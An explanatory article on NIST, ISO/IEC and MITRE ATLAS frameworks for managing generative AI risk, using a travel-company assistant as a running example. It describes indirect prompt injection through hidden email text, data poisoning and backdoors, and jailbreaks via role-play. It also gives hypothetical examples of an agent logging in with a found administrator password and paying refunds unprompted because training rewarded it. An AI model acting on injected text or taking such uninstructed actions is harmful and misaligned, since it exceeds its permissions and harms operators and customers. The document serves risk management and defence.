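# NIST, ISO and MITRE ATLAS frameworks for managing the risks of generative AI

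## What are these frameworks for, and what can go wrong with a generative model?

Generative AI means models that produce text, images, code or other content, including the language models behind chatbots and AI agents. An AI agent is a model connected to tools so it can act with limited supervision. An organisation that builds or uses a generative model has to work out what could go wrong, which risks matter most, and what to do about them. Most organisations take their method from three sources: the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST); a family of standards that the international bodies ISO and IEC publish jointly; and ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the US non-profit MITRE.

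Risk management is much older than generative AI. Banks, hospitals and chemical plants follow the same basic procedure, and NIST and ISO built their AI documents on it.

### The risk management cycle

The best-known description of the procedure is ISO 31000, a standard for any organisation and any type of risk, whose current edition is ISO's *Risk management* (2018). The procedure runs as a cycle. Suppose a travel company wants an AI assistant to answer customers' emails, look up bookings and issue refunds. The company first sets the context: what the assistant will do, whom it could affect, and which outcomes the company will tolerate. It might accept a mistaken refund of fifty euros but not a leaked passport number. Next, the company identifies what could happen. For instance, a fraudster could talk the assistant into a refund, or the assistant could invent a cancellation policy. The company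 then analyses each event by estimating how likely it is and how bad it would be, and evaluates the result against the limits it set at the start. ISO calls identification, analysis and evaluation together risk assessment, though Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems*, count only identification and analysis.

The company then decides how to treat the risk. It can drop the refund feature, cap the amount, insure against the loss, or accept the risk as it stands. A cap is a control, which ISO defines as a measure that maintains or modifies risk. ISO warns that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect", so if a company installs a filter, only testing will show whether the filter has reduced the risk. The risk that remains after treatment is called residual risk. *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter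 of NIST's AI RMF, points out that documenting residual risk forces the provider to think the risks through and lets users know how the system could harm them.

Finally, the company monitors the assistant in use and repeats the earlier steps when something changes. This happens often with generative AI, as when the supplier replaces the model, staff connect a new tool, or customers find uses that nobody planned for. NIST also cautions that risks measured in the laboratory may differ from those that emerge in operation, and that some risks lie dormant early on and grow as the system evolves.

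Neither NIST nor ISO fixes a level of acceptable risk. NIST leaves risk tolerance, meaning an organisation's readiness to bear risk in order to achieve its objectives, to the organisation, its sector and the law. Two companies can therefore follow the AI RMF with equal care and reach different decisions about whether to release the same assistant. But NIST does say that where significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage the risks.

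### Two definitions of risk

In the AI RMF, risk is a composite measure of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. NIST gives no formula, but a common one multiplies the two:

risk = probability × consequence

Suppose the travel company estimates that a serious data leak has a one in 50 chance of happening each year and would cost €1 million. Multiplying the two gives a risk of €20,000 a year. An event with a one in 50,000 chance and a cost of €1 billion gives the same figure, though it would probably bankrupt the company. Many organisations therefore plot likelihood and severity on separate axes of a grid instead of multiplying them.

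ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". An effect is any deviation, good or bad, from what the organisation expected. The definition ties risk to what the organisation is trying to achieve and does not mention probability.

The ISO and NIST definitions of risk are more similar than they look. ISO adds in a note that people usually express risk in terms of its sources, possible events, their consequences and their likelihood. NIST adapted some of its text from ISO 31000, including the point that consequences can be opportunities as well as threats.

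NIST and ISO differ on whose losses count. NIST lists individuals, groups, communities, organisations, society, the environment and the planet. Under ISO's wording, harm to an outsider is a risk only so far as it affects an objective, so a company whose only objective is revenue could leave out a customer who loses money on the assistant's bad advice and never complains. ISO's definition of a stakeholder includes anyone a decision can affect, but to close this gap the company itself has to make the safety of outsiders one of its objectives.

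ISO and NIST also differ on measuring risk. ISO accepts a likelihood expressed in general terms ("rare", "likely") or as a mathematical probability. NIST calls risk a measure but acknowledges that poorly understood AI risks are hard to measure, whether in numbers or in words. It therefore concludes that an organisation's inability to measure a risk does not show whether the risk is high or low.

### Who writes the documents, and what kind each one is

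NIST is an agency of the US Department of Commerce that develops measurement methods and technical guidance. It does not regulate AI companies. Its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a voluntary set of outcomes for an organisation to work towards, grouped under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage). According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, the agency released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023 and added the Generative AI Profile, which applies the framework to twelve risks of generative AI, on 26 July 2024. NIST issues no certificate for following either document. By contrast, Irigoyen and colleagues describe Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act, which legally requires providers of high-risk systems to run a documented risk management system.

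On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor to version 1.0, titled SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. "SI" stands for super intelligence, a term that an executive order of 29 September 2026 directs federal agencies to use for AI in official communications (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). The term refers to AI in general, not to a more capable kind of system.

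ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is a worldwide federation of national standards bodies. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) does similar work for electrical and electronic technology, and a joint committee of the two writes the AI standards. Some of these contain requirements and others contain only advice. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines by which an organisation runs its AI work. It is certifiable, so an independent auditor can check an organisation against the requirements and issue a certificate. ISO/IEC 23894 is a guidance standard that adapts the ISO 31000 procedure to AI. Irigoyen and colleagues list both as "certifiable", but ISO/IEC 23894 is not, because it contains no requirements for an auditor to check. ISO 31000 is also guidance, and ISO states that it is not for certification,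 though auditors can use it as a benchmark. ISO is preparing a third edition of ISO 31000 and has closed the comment period on the committee draft.

MITRE runs research centres for the US government. Security teams know it mainly for ATT&CK, a catalogue of how intruders behave inside ordinary computer networks. ATLAS is the counterpart for AI systems. It arranges attacks in a matrix of tactics (attackers' aims) and techniques (their ways of achieving them). It contains no management process and no requirements that an auditor could certify a company against. The travel company would use ATLAS while identifying risks, to learn what an attacker might try against the assistant. It would use the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001 to decide who does that work, how often, and who signs off on the result.

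### How a generative model works

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The developer collects an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the web, and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training software has the model predict each token from the ones before it and adjusts the weights to make the correct token more probable. This produces a model that can continue any text. To make it useful, the developer trains it further on examples of good answers and on scores for the model's own attempts. A company that buys access may adapt it again with its own data. At deployment, the company writes standing instructions for the model (the system prompt), gives it documents to search, and perhaps connects it to tools such as a mailbox or a payment system.

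What the model computes at each step is still the probability of the next token given all the tokens so far:

P(next token | token 1, token 2, …, token *n*)

The model receives everything about its current task in that one sequence. When a customer writes to the travel company, software joins the system prompt, the customer's email, the booking record and any web page the assistant has opened into a single string of tokens. Special markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to prioritize the operator's instructions over text in a document. This training makes a model less likely to obey a stray instruction, but does not rule it out. In older software, a programmer can send a database its command and the customer's data separately, and the database will then never run the data as a command. Ordinary language models have no equivalent, because instructions and data reach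 them through the same channel.

### The main security risks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a NIST taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, sets out a vocabulary for attacks on AI. According to the OECD's summary, it classifies attacks by the attacker's goal (compromising the system's availability, integrity or privacy), capabilities and access, and knowledge of the learning process. For generative AI, it covers supply-chain attacks, direct and indirect prompt injection, misuse, and the security of agents. Most of the dangers come from how developers build and deploy the models.

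The shared channel makes prompt injection possible, where text makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In the direct form, the attacker types the text into the model's input. In the indirect form, the text is in content that the model reads while doing something else. For example, a fraudster emails the travel company and, in white letters on a white background, tells the assistant to forward the last ten bookings to an outside address. No employee sees this line, but the model receives it with the rest of the email.

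In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with training or reference data so that the model learns or repeats what the attacker wants. For example, someone might edit a page that the assistant consults so that it gives customers a false bank account for their payments. Poisoned training data can also plant a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular phrase appears in the input. Poisoned reference data is usually easier to fix because the company can correct the page, whereas a backdoor is in the model's weights and removing it may require retraining.

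A model's weights are expensive to produce, but they are stored in a file, so an intruder can steal the model by copying it. Thieves without access to the file can imitate the model by sending it many questions and training a cheaper one on the answers. Training data can also leak, because models memorise parts of it. If a company adapts a model on old customer emails, a stranger may be able to extract a customer's home address from the model.

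Most companies don't build all of this themselves. They take the model from one supplier, the adaptation data from another and the connecting software from a third. An attacker who compromises one supplier can reach all of its customers. For example, a developer might download a free model whose file contains hidden code that runs as soon as the developer loads the model.

A user with ordinary access can misuse the model, for example by having the travel assistant write messages that trick other travellers into giving up their card details. If the developer has trained the model to refuse such requests, the user may try to get round the refusal with a role-play or a false claim of authority.

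The remaining risk is uninstructed actions, which matter most for agents. These are significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take. Suppose the company tells its agent to correct a booking, and its instructions don't mention passwords. The booking system denies access, and the agent then finds an administrator's password in an old email and logs in with it.

### An attacker, a user or the model itself

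Researchers sort AI risks in many ways. The AI Risk Repository by Slattery and colleagues, which Irigoyen and colleagues describe, sorts them by which entity caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and when it happened. For the security of generative models, the first two questions lead to three sources of harm: an attacker who interferes with a system from outside or through its suppliers; a user with bad intent who abuses legitimate access; and the model itself, which can malfunction, for example by inventing a cancellation policy, or take an action no one instructed it to take.

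US government guidance now makes similar distinctions. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) bulletin announced a report on a May 2026 meeting of more than 400 participants. The report covers cyberattacks on AI systems alongside harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published in October by NIST, the NSA (the US signals intelligence agency) and CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency), is more precise. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent's significant uninstructed actions compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. The agencies exclude actions that result from prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor, on the ground that somebody did instruct the agent in those cases.

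The agencies also distinguish cybersecurity incidents, in which the target is a computer system or its information, from control incidents, in which the source is the AI system. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers without anyone directing it to. But a control incident may involve no hacking. The agencies' examples include unauthorised payments, messages to outsiders and the movement of physical machinery.

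A real event can be hard to classify. Suppose the travel company finds an unexplained €900 refund in its accounts. An attacker may have triggered it with a hidden line in an email, a customer may have talked the assistant into it with a made-up bereavement, or the assistant may have paid unprompted because its training had rewarded it for closing complaints quickly. The payment record looks the same in every case, so the company can only distinguish them with a log of what the model read and did beforehand. The remedies also differ. The company can screen incoming email to guard against the attacker and close the dishonest customer's account, but neither step would fix a fault in the model's training. A €100 cap on refunds would have limited the loss in all three cases.

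## What does the NIST framework ask an organisation to do?

Somebody at the travel company has to set the refund cap, make sure the assistant's logs exist, and notice when a change of supplier has made both out of date. The AI RMF describes an organisation in which people do this work well. The central chapter of version 1.0, NIST's *AI RMF Core*, sorts the work into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. NIST splits these into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory states an outcome, such as staff and partners receiving training in AI risk, and the organisation decides how to achieve it.

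| Function | Categories | Subcategories | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 6 | 19 | Policies, responsibilities, training, suppliers |
| Map | 5 | 18 | The system's purpose, setting and possible effects |
| Measure | 4 | 22 | Tests, metrics and monitoring |
| Manage | 4 | 13 | Decisions, treatment of risks, response to incidents |

Govern applies to the whole organisation, while the other three functions can apply to individual AI systems. NIST expects most users to put Govern in place first, then Map, and then Measure or Manage. It allows any order, though, and expects users to repeat the work throughout a system's life.

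The functions roughly follow the ISO 31000 cycle. Map covers setting the context and identifying what could happen, Measure covers analysis, and Manage covers evaluation and treatment. However, NIST puts one part of analysis, estimating each impact's likelihood and size, under Map. In practice, the company makes a first estimate during Map and corrects it once it has test results.

### The four functions

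Under Govern, the company keeps an inventory of its AI systems, finds out which laws apply to them, writes down who is responsible for what, and plans how to retire a system safely. Its executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk. NIST also asks the company to pass outsiders' feedback to the people who built the system and to have a contingency plan in case a high-risk supplier fails. For example, a company that rents its model should decide in advance who will answer the emails if the supplier goes offline.

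In Map, the company studies one system in its setting. It records what the assistant is for, who will use it, the limits of its knowledge and how people will supervise it. It then describes each possible effect, good or bad, and estimates its likelihood and size from past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and comments from people outside the team. After this, NIST expects the company to make an initial decision on whether to go ahead. The company might find that a simple online form could handle nine refund requests in ten, without the risk of someone persuading the assistant to pay.

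Measure is the longest function because one of its categories, Measure 2, contains 13 subcategories on testing. The company starts with the most serious risks it found under Map and chooses a way to measure each one. If it can't measure a risk, it should record that, so that no one mistakes a missing test for a passed one. Testing begins before release, under conditions close to those of real use, and continues while the system is running. NIST wants people who did not build the system to help assess it, and it wants the company to check whether the tests were effective.

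In the Manage function, the company acts on what it has learned. It decides whether the system should go ahead, ranks the risks by impact, likelihood and the resources available, and chooses a treatment for the most important ones. It records the residual risk for customers and for anyone who buys the system from it. Somebody must have the authority and the technical means to switch the assistant off if it behaves in ways the company did not intend. The company also monitors suppliers' models after purchase, recovers from incidents, and tells the people affected.

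### What would satisfy a subcategory

NIST does not prescribe evidence for any subcategory. An online companion, the AI RMF Playbook, suggests actions for each one, which are also voluntary. But a subcategory's wording usually gives a good idea of what evidence a sceptical colleague could ask to see.

Govern 1.6 begins, "Mechanisms are in place to inventory AI systems". A spreadsheet filled in only once would be weak evidence of this. A better inventory would list each system's owner, supplier, model version, connected tools and date of last check, and a purchasing rule would stop teams from connecting a model without adding an entry. A reviewer could test the inventory by picking three AI products from the company's invoices and checking that each is listed.

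Map 1.5 reads: "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." The travel company could write that it accepts mistaken refunds of up to fifty euros, and that the assistant must never send a passport number to the wrong person. A promise to take safety seriously would not be enough. The date on the document also matters, because a company that sets its tolerance after seeing the test results can always choose one that those results meet.

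Under Measure 2.7, the organisation should have "evaluated and documented" the system's security and resilience. The evidence would normally be a test report that names the attacks, the model version, the testers and the results. Read literally, the subcategory is satisfied even if the system did badly in the test. Measure 2.6, which covers safety, is stricter because the organisation has to demonstrate that the system is safe and that the residual risk is within its tolerance. The organisation decides how to respond to a security weakness only under Manage, so a reviewer who sees a completed Measure 2.7 should ask what was decided afterwards.

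Much of the evidence will be paperwork, since 15 of the 18 Map subcategories call for some kind of documentation. An outsider can use these records to reconstruct how the company reached a decision, but thorough records don't mean the decision was good.

### Seven characteristics of trustworthy AI

NIST's *Executive Summary* of the framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, which the tests under Measure 2 check for. A system should be valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; protective of privacy; and fair. The subcategories Measure 2.5 to 2.11 cover one characteristic each, in that order.

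A valid assistant does the job the company bought it for, and a reliable one keeps doing it. A safe system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment. A secure system can resist attacks, and a resilient one can withstand or recover from unexpected events, whether deliberate or not. Transparency lets people find out what the system did, and accountability means that someone answers for it. An explanation describes how the system arrived at an output, while an interpretation describes what the output means in its setting. Explanation is especially hard for a large language model because it computes its answer using billions of weights. Privacy and fairness have their everyday meanings, though NIST speaks of managing harmful bias, not eliminating all bias.

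These aims can conflict. If the travel company keeps full logs of every email the assistant reads, it can investigate a strange refund, but it also holds a large store of private correspondence. A filter that blocks oddly worded messages might stop some attacks but also block customers writing in their second language. NIST does not rank the seven characteristics, although it treats validity and reliability as the basis for the others, and accountability and transparency as relevant to all. It wants the organisation to measure the trade-off so that managers can see what they are giving up.

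### Why NIST sets no risk tolerance and no pass mark

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) does not prescribe a risk tolerance, mainly because acceptable risk depends on the use, and the framework is written for organisations of every sector and size. A hospital might not accept an error rate that a travel company could, and the travel company may tolerate less risk once customers or the law expect more.

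AI risk is also hard to measure. A pass mark needs a test that people trust, and in 2023 NIST found no consensus on robust ways to measure AI risk across different uses. It warned that organisations can oversimplify a metric, game it or come to rely on it in unexpected ways. It also thought that trying to remove all risk could divert staff and money from the most serious dangers.

One drawback of this approach, which NIST acknowledges, is that a risk management framework may be hard to apply where people cannot yet settle what risk is tolerable. Another is that organisations can choose which categories and subcategories to apply, so a company that says it follows the AI RMF could mean all 72 outcomes or only a handful. Even so, some US lawmakers have written the framework into state law, as Dhiman notes in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026). To understand a company's claim, a customer would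 need to ask which subcategories it applied, to which system, and what risk tolerance it set.

The Generative AI Profile goes a little further, as one of its suggested actions under Govern 1.3 is to set minimum performance thresholds and review them before approving deployment. The organisation would still choose the thresholds, but would have to do so before deciding whether to deploy.

### The Generative AI Profile

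A profile applies the framework to a particular technology, sector or use. The Generative AI Profile lists twelve risks that generative models either create or make worse.

| Risk | What it includes |
|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Confabulation | Confident false statements, such as an invented cancellation policy |
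| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement, or encouragement of self-harm |
| Data privacy | Leaks of personal data, or inferences about a person from other data |
| Environmental impacts | The energy and other resources that models consume |
| Harmful bias and homogenization | Worse results for some groups, or outputs that become too alike |
| Human-AI configuration | People relying on a system too much, avoiding it without reason, or treating it as a person |
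| Information integrity | False or misleading content, including large disinformation campaigns |
| Information security | Help for hackers, and attacks on the AI system itself |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected works, or exposure of trade secrets |
| Obscene, degrading and/or abusive content | Synthetic sexual images of children, or of adults without their consent |
| Value chain and component integration | Third-party data, models and software that nobody has vetted properly |

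The list mixes different kinds of category. Confabulation is something a model does, intellectual property is an area of law, and the value chain is a place where any kind of problem can enter. One event can therefore fall under several headings. If a poisoned dataset from a supplier makes the assistant leak home addresses, the company could file the event under value chain, information security or data privacy.

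NIST mostly limited itself to risks for which it already had evidence. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* reports that the Profile gives a reason for this focus, which is that unknown or speculative risks are difficult to estimate. The choice kept the document practical, but it was based on the evidence available in mid-2024. NIST has not revised the list as models have gained tools and taken on longer tasks.

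Under information security, NIST warns that generative models can make attacks on other systems easier, for instance by helping someone find a software flaw or write a convincing phishing email. They also give attackers a new target, since an organisation that installs a model becomes exposed to data poisoning and to direct and indirect prompt injection. NIST also includes the protection of training data, code and model weights, and adds that conventional cybersecurity practices may have to change to cover these points of attack.

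The value chain entry covers datasets, pre-trained models, software libraries and other components that come from third parties. Older software also relies on third-party components, but NIST says generative AI makes the risk greater because the training data may be too large for people to check, and models are so expensive to train that many products depend on the same few. It can also be hard to trace a fault to one component. The travel company might notice the assistant's answers getting worse but be unable to tell whether the cause is the supplier's latest model, the adaptation data or the search software.

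The Profile contains more than 200 suggested actions, and NIST attaches each one to a subcategory of the AI RMF. The label MS-2.7-007, for example, marks the seventh action under Measure 2.7. Each action is listed with the risks it addresses, often more than one. A security manager can therefore search the Profile for "information security" and collect actions from all four functions, while a colleague responsible for testing can go straight to Measure. Some subcategories have no generative AI actions, so the Profile supplements the framework rather than replacing it.

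Some actions are much more concrete than others. For third-party risk, NIST suggests contracts that set security requirements, a clause allowing the customer to evaluate the supplier's processes, and a list of approved providers. A company could adopt these quickly with its lawyers' help. The actions for contingency planning include testing fallback arrangements, which may mean going back to manual work. Other actions involve measuring how well a safeguard performs, but NIST gives no method for doing so.

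### One action, from risk to evidence

The travel company worries about prompt injection, specifically that a hidden line in an email will make the assistant forward other customers' bookings to a stranger. In the Profile, this risk falls under information security. Under Map, the company notes that the assistant can read the mailbox, search bookings and send messages. It estimates that it will receive 2,000 hostile emails a year and records as its risk tolerance that no customer's passport number may reach a stranger.

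The matching action, MS-2.7-007, is red-teaming, which means attacking the system to find its weaknesses. NIST lists prompt injection among the attacks to try. The company asks testers who did not build the assistant to attack a copy with the same model, system prompt and tools, but fictitious bookings. They send it 300 emails containing hidden instructions, and nine work. That is a success rate of 3%, or about 60 leaks a year at the expected volume, which is well outside the tolerance.

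Under Manage, the company holds back the release and installs a filter that removes hidden text. In a second round, none of 300 new attacks succeeds. This does not put the risk at zero. NIST asks for measures of uncertainty alongside test results, and in this case the calculation is short. If each attack succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no success in *n* attempts is

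(1 − *p*)^*n*

Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. With 300 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1% (at the 95% confidence level), which would mean up to 20 leaks a year. This estimate assumes that real attackers send emails like the testers', but an attacker who learns about the filter will look for a way round it.

The company therefore adds a control that does not depend on the model's behaviour. The mail software now blocks any email that would send booking details to an address not on the booking. The testers confirm that the block works, and a named executive approves the release.

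The resulting file contains the tolerance, the test plan, both sets of results, the two changes, the approval and a description of the residual risk. It would serve as evidence for Map 1.5, Measure 2.7 and several subcategories of Manage. It would go out of date when the supplier replaced the model, so the company would need a rule for repeating the test.

### The revision of the framework

NIST planned from the start to revise the AI RMF, and promised in version 1.0 to formally review it by 2028. Small changes would produce version 1.1, and only a major revision would change the first digit. The White House began pushing for a revision before the 2028 deadline.

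In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the Trump administration instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from version 1.0 of the framework, according to NIST's summary. The instruction applies most clearly to Govern 3, a category on workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. But that category also includes Govern 3.2, which covers who oversees an AI system and in what role. Deleting the whole category would remove this outcome, which matters for security, unless NIST moved it elsewhere. Measure 2.12 covers environmental impact but doesn't mention climate change. Misinformation is covered mainly in the Generative AI Profile, under information integrity, and NIST's summary of the instruction doesn't mention the Profile.

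In April 2026, NIST published a concept note for a further profile, on AI in critical infrastructure. The note outlines what the profile might cover, so organisations had nothing new to apply yet. NIST has also been drafting a Cyber AI Profile and a set of control overlays for securing AI systems.

Version 1.0 of the AI RMF was still current in August 2026, although several websites had wrongly reported that version 2.0 came out that spring. In July and August, NIST's online edition of 1.0 opened with a notice that a revised version was in progress, and Dhiman, writing in the middle of the year, also treats 1.0 as the current text.

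The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the order renaming AI on 29 September, and by the next day NIST's general page on AI was titled *Super intelligence* (2017). New publications also use the new name. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft edition of its taxonomy of attacks that focuses on "Agentic SI Systems", its new name for AI agents, with comments due by 18 December. Version 1.0 of the framework keeps its old title, so anyone looking for NIST's guidance now has to search for both terms.

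The draft SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 followed on 9 December. The illustration with NIST's announcement shows Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, so these four functions will probably remain. However, NIST's numbering rule, which also applies to companion documents, makes 2.0 a major revision. The Generative AI Profile may therefore need a new edition, since its actions are labelled with the subcategories of version 1.0.

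Version 1.0 remains the current framework until NIST publishes a final text. A company starting now can file its evidence under the existing subcategory numbers, but it would be wise to also describe in words what each item shows, because a test report will still be useful if Measure 2.7 is renumbered.

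## What do the ISO standards require, and what does a certificate show?

A company that follows the AI RMF assesses its own work. Suppose a hotel chain is about to share guests' details with the travel company and wants independent evidence that the company manages its AI assistant well. The hotel chain can ask for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which the travel company can get only by passing an outside audit.

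In ISO's documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. A certification audit tests only the requirements, so a supplier that claims to "follow ISO" may be referring to advice that no auditor has checked. Five standards matter most for generative AI:

| Standard | First edition | Subject | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | December 2023 | How an organisation manages its AI work | Requirements |
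| ISO/IEC 23894 | February 2023 | AI risk management | Guidance |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | May 2025 | Assessing an AI system's effects on people and society | Guidance |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | July 2025 | Bodies that certify organisations under ISO/IEC 42001 | Requirements |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | October 2026 | Attacks on AI systems | Guidance |

The 2023 text of ISO/IEC 42001 is still current. On 13 March 2026, the European standards body CEN adopted the text of ISO/IEC (2023) unchanged. ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, so a review of ISO/IEC 23894 is due by 2028.

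ISO sells these texts, and most people who rely on a certificate have never read the standard behind it. ISO (2025) charges 159 Swiss francs for the 31-page ISO/IEC 42006. The free preview of ISO/IEC 42001 ends before the list of controls, so the hotel chain would have to buy the standard to see what the travel company's auditor was checking.

### ISO/IEC 42001 step by step

The requirements in ISO/IEC (2023) follow the same order as those in ISO 9001 (quality) and ISO/IEC 27001 (information security). A company that already follows one of those standards can cover AI in its existing audits and management meetings.

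The company first decides what its AI management system will cover and writes this scope down. It considers the law, its contracts and the expectations of customers and regulators. It must also determine whether climate change is relevant, a topic the White House has told NIST to remove from the AI RMF. The company then works out its own role. The travel company is both a customer of the model's supplier and a provider of the assistant to travellers. The scope can be narrow. If the travel company includes the email assistant but not the model that sets its prices, the certificate will not cover that model.

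Top management must then adopt an AI policy that suits the company's purpose, provides a basis for setting objectives, and commits the company to meeting its obligations and improving the management system. Management must also give someone the authority to keep the system in line with the standard and to report on how well it is working.

The next step is risk assessment, which has the same parts as in ISO 31000. The company must first set criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. ISO requires a method that can produce "consistent, valid and comparable results" when people repeat it. If one manager at the travel company rates a leak "minor" and another rates it "severe", the company needs to define those words more clearly.

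ISO 31000 ties risk to an organisation's objectives, which could leave out harm to outsiders. ISO/IEC 42001 partly closes this gap. It defines risk simply as the "effect of uncertainty" and requires the organisation to assess consequences for individuals and societies as well as for itself. But the organisation still identifies risks by looking for those that help or hinder its own AI objectives, so it could overlook a harm that doesn't affect them.

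The impact assessment makes such an oversight less likely because it starts from the people affected. The company has to define a process for assessing how an AI system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies. The travel company's risk assessment might concentrate on fraudulent refunds, but its impact assessment should also consider a traveller stranded at night who writes in poor English and cannot get past the assistant to a person.

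In risk treatment, the company chooses what to do about each risk and which controls it needs. It then compares these controls with the reference list in Annex A to check that it has not missed any necessary ones. It can leave out a listed control if it can justify the omission. It may also have to add others, because ISO states that the list is not exhaustive.

The company records the outcome in a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and gives reasons for including them and for excluding others. A company that only rents a finished model might exclude a control on preparing training data because it prepares none. If it later adapts the model with old customer emails, that reason no longer holds and it has to revise the statement. Designated managers must approve the treatment plan and accept the risk that remains.

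The company then carries out the plan. It repeats its risk and impact assessments at planned intervals and when something significant changes, such as the supplier's model. It also conducts internal audits, and top management reviews the results.

ISO calls a company's failure to meet a requirement, such as one found in an audit, a nonconformity. The company must deal with the cause as well as the individual case. Suppose an internal auditor picks ten recent changes to the assistant and finds that two went live without a new risk assessment. Completing the two missing assessments would fix those cases. A corrective action would address the cause, for example by changing the release software to block any update without an assessment attached.

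### The controls in Annex A

Dhiman counts 38 controls in Annex A, under nine objectives.

| Group | Controls | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 3 | The AI policy, its fit with other policies, and its review |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Roles, and a way for people to report concerns |
| Resources | 5 | Records of the data, tools, computers and skills a system depends on |
| Impact assessment | 4 | Effects on individuals, groups and societies |
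| Life cycle | 9 | Design, testing, release, monitoring, documentation and logs |
| Data | 5 | Acquisition, quality, origin and preparation |
| Information for interested parties | 4 | User documentation, outside reports of harm, and notice of incidents |
| Use | 3 | Responsible use, in line with the system's intended purpose |
| Third parties and customers | 3 | Division of responsibilities, suppliers, and customers' needs |

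For a generative model, the data controls are a first defence against poisoning. A company that records where its data came from can trace a false bank account number to the page that contained it and find what else came from the same source. These controls are harder to apply to a rented model, since the supplier may not disclose its training data. The travel company can still apply them to the data it uses to adapt the model and to the documents the assistant searches.

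The supplier controls cover part of this gap. The company needs a process to make sure that what it buys fits its own approach to responsible AI, and it must settle who is responsible for what. If the assistant leaks a passport number, for instance, the contract should make clear whether the travel company or the model's supplier investigates.

The life cycle group includes tests before release, monitoring afterwards and event logs. The company can decide at which stages to keep logs, but it must keep them at least while the system is in use. The travel company would need these logs to trace an unexplained refund. The controls on information for others include a plan for telling users about incidents.

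None of the 38 control titles names an attack, so a company has to identify prompt injection in its own risk assessment and then choose suitable measures, perhaps from another source. Annex B contains about 25 pages of advice on implementing the controls. The company has to consider this advice but does not have to follow it.

### Guidance on risk and impact

ISO/IEC 23894 gives more detailed guidance on managing risk. It adds a list of AI risk sources to the ISO 31000 procedure and explains how risk management fits into a system's life cycle. ISO/IEC 42001 refers to it only in notes, which contain no requirements, so the travel company could use the AI RMF to assess risk and still obtain a certificate. ISO encourages organisations to combine the standard with other accepted frameworks, and cites the AI RMF for its description of people's roles during a system's life.

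ISO/IEC 42005 does the same for impact assessments. It advises on when to carry one out, whom to consider and how to document the result. A company can be certified without following this guidance, but an auditor will still check that it has a process for assessing impacts and uses it.

### What the auditor examines

Under the general ISO rules for certifying management systems, an initial audit has two stages. The auditors first review the documents and check whether the company is ready. They then interview staff, watch them work and examine a sample of records to see whether people do what the documents describe. According to Dhiman, a certificate is typically valid for three years, with annual surveillance audits.

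The final draft of ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025) bases the length of an audit on the number of people involved in the AI life cycle, with adjustments for other factors. Headcount is a reasonable guide to how many interviews the auditors need, but a weaker one to how much damage an AI system could do, since a team of four can run an assistant that handles a million emails.

An auditor at the travel company might start with one entry in the risk register, such as hidden instructions in emails. The auditor would ask who rated the risk, which criteria they used, which controls they chose and whether these appear in the statement of applicability. The auditor would then ask for the report on the attack tests, the manager's approval and proof that the company repeated the tests after its supplier replaced the model. If the company's own plan calls for repeating the tests and that proof is missing,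 the auditor has found a nonconformity.

The auditor does not have to test the assistant by attacking it. The rules for certifiers (ISO/IEC, 2025) require each auditor to have at least four years of full-time work in IT or data protection, and at least one year of work with AI systems. Auditors also need at least 24 hours of training that covers audits of AI management systems, and recent experience of auditing management systems. The audit team must collectively know all the Annex A controls and understand AI risk assessment, but the rules on competence do not require experience in breaking into models.

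Few people had audited AI management systems when these rules came out. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) describes the certification of these systems as a new market. The rules expect an audit team leader to have gained experience under someone who has conducted at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Until the end of 2027, audits of information security systems can count instead.

Other rules protect the auditors' independence. A certification body may not advise a client on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and may not carry out the client's internal audits, even if it calls them something else. It can point out an opportunity for improvement but may not recommend a specific solution.

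A client may withhold confidential material, including source code and raw data. The certification body then decides whether it can still audit the management system adequately. If it cannot, the audit must wait until the client grants access. Auditors can therefore certify a company without seeing its AI system's code if they judge the other evidence sufficient.

### What a certificate shows

A certificate shows that an auditor found a working management system within the stated scope. As Danish Standards' *ISO/IEC 42001* explains, the standard deals with AI across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". It sets no maximum success rate for prompt injection or any other attack.

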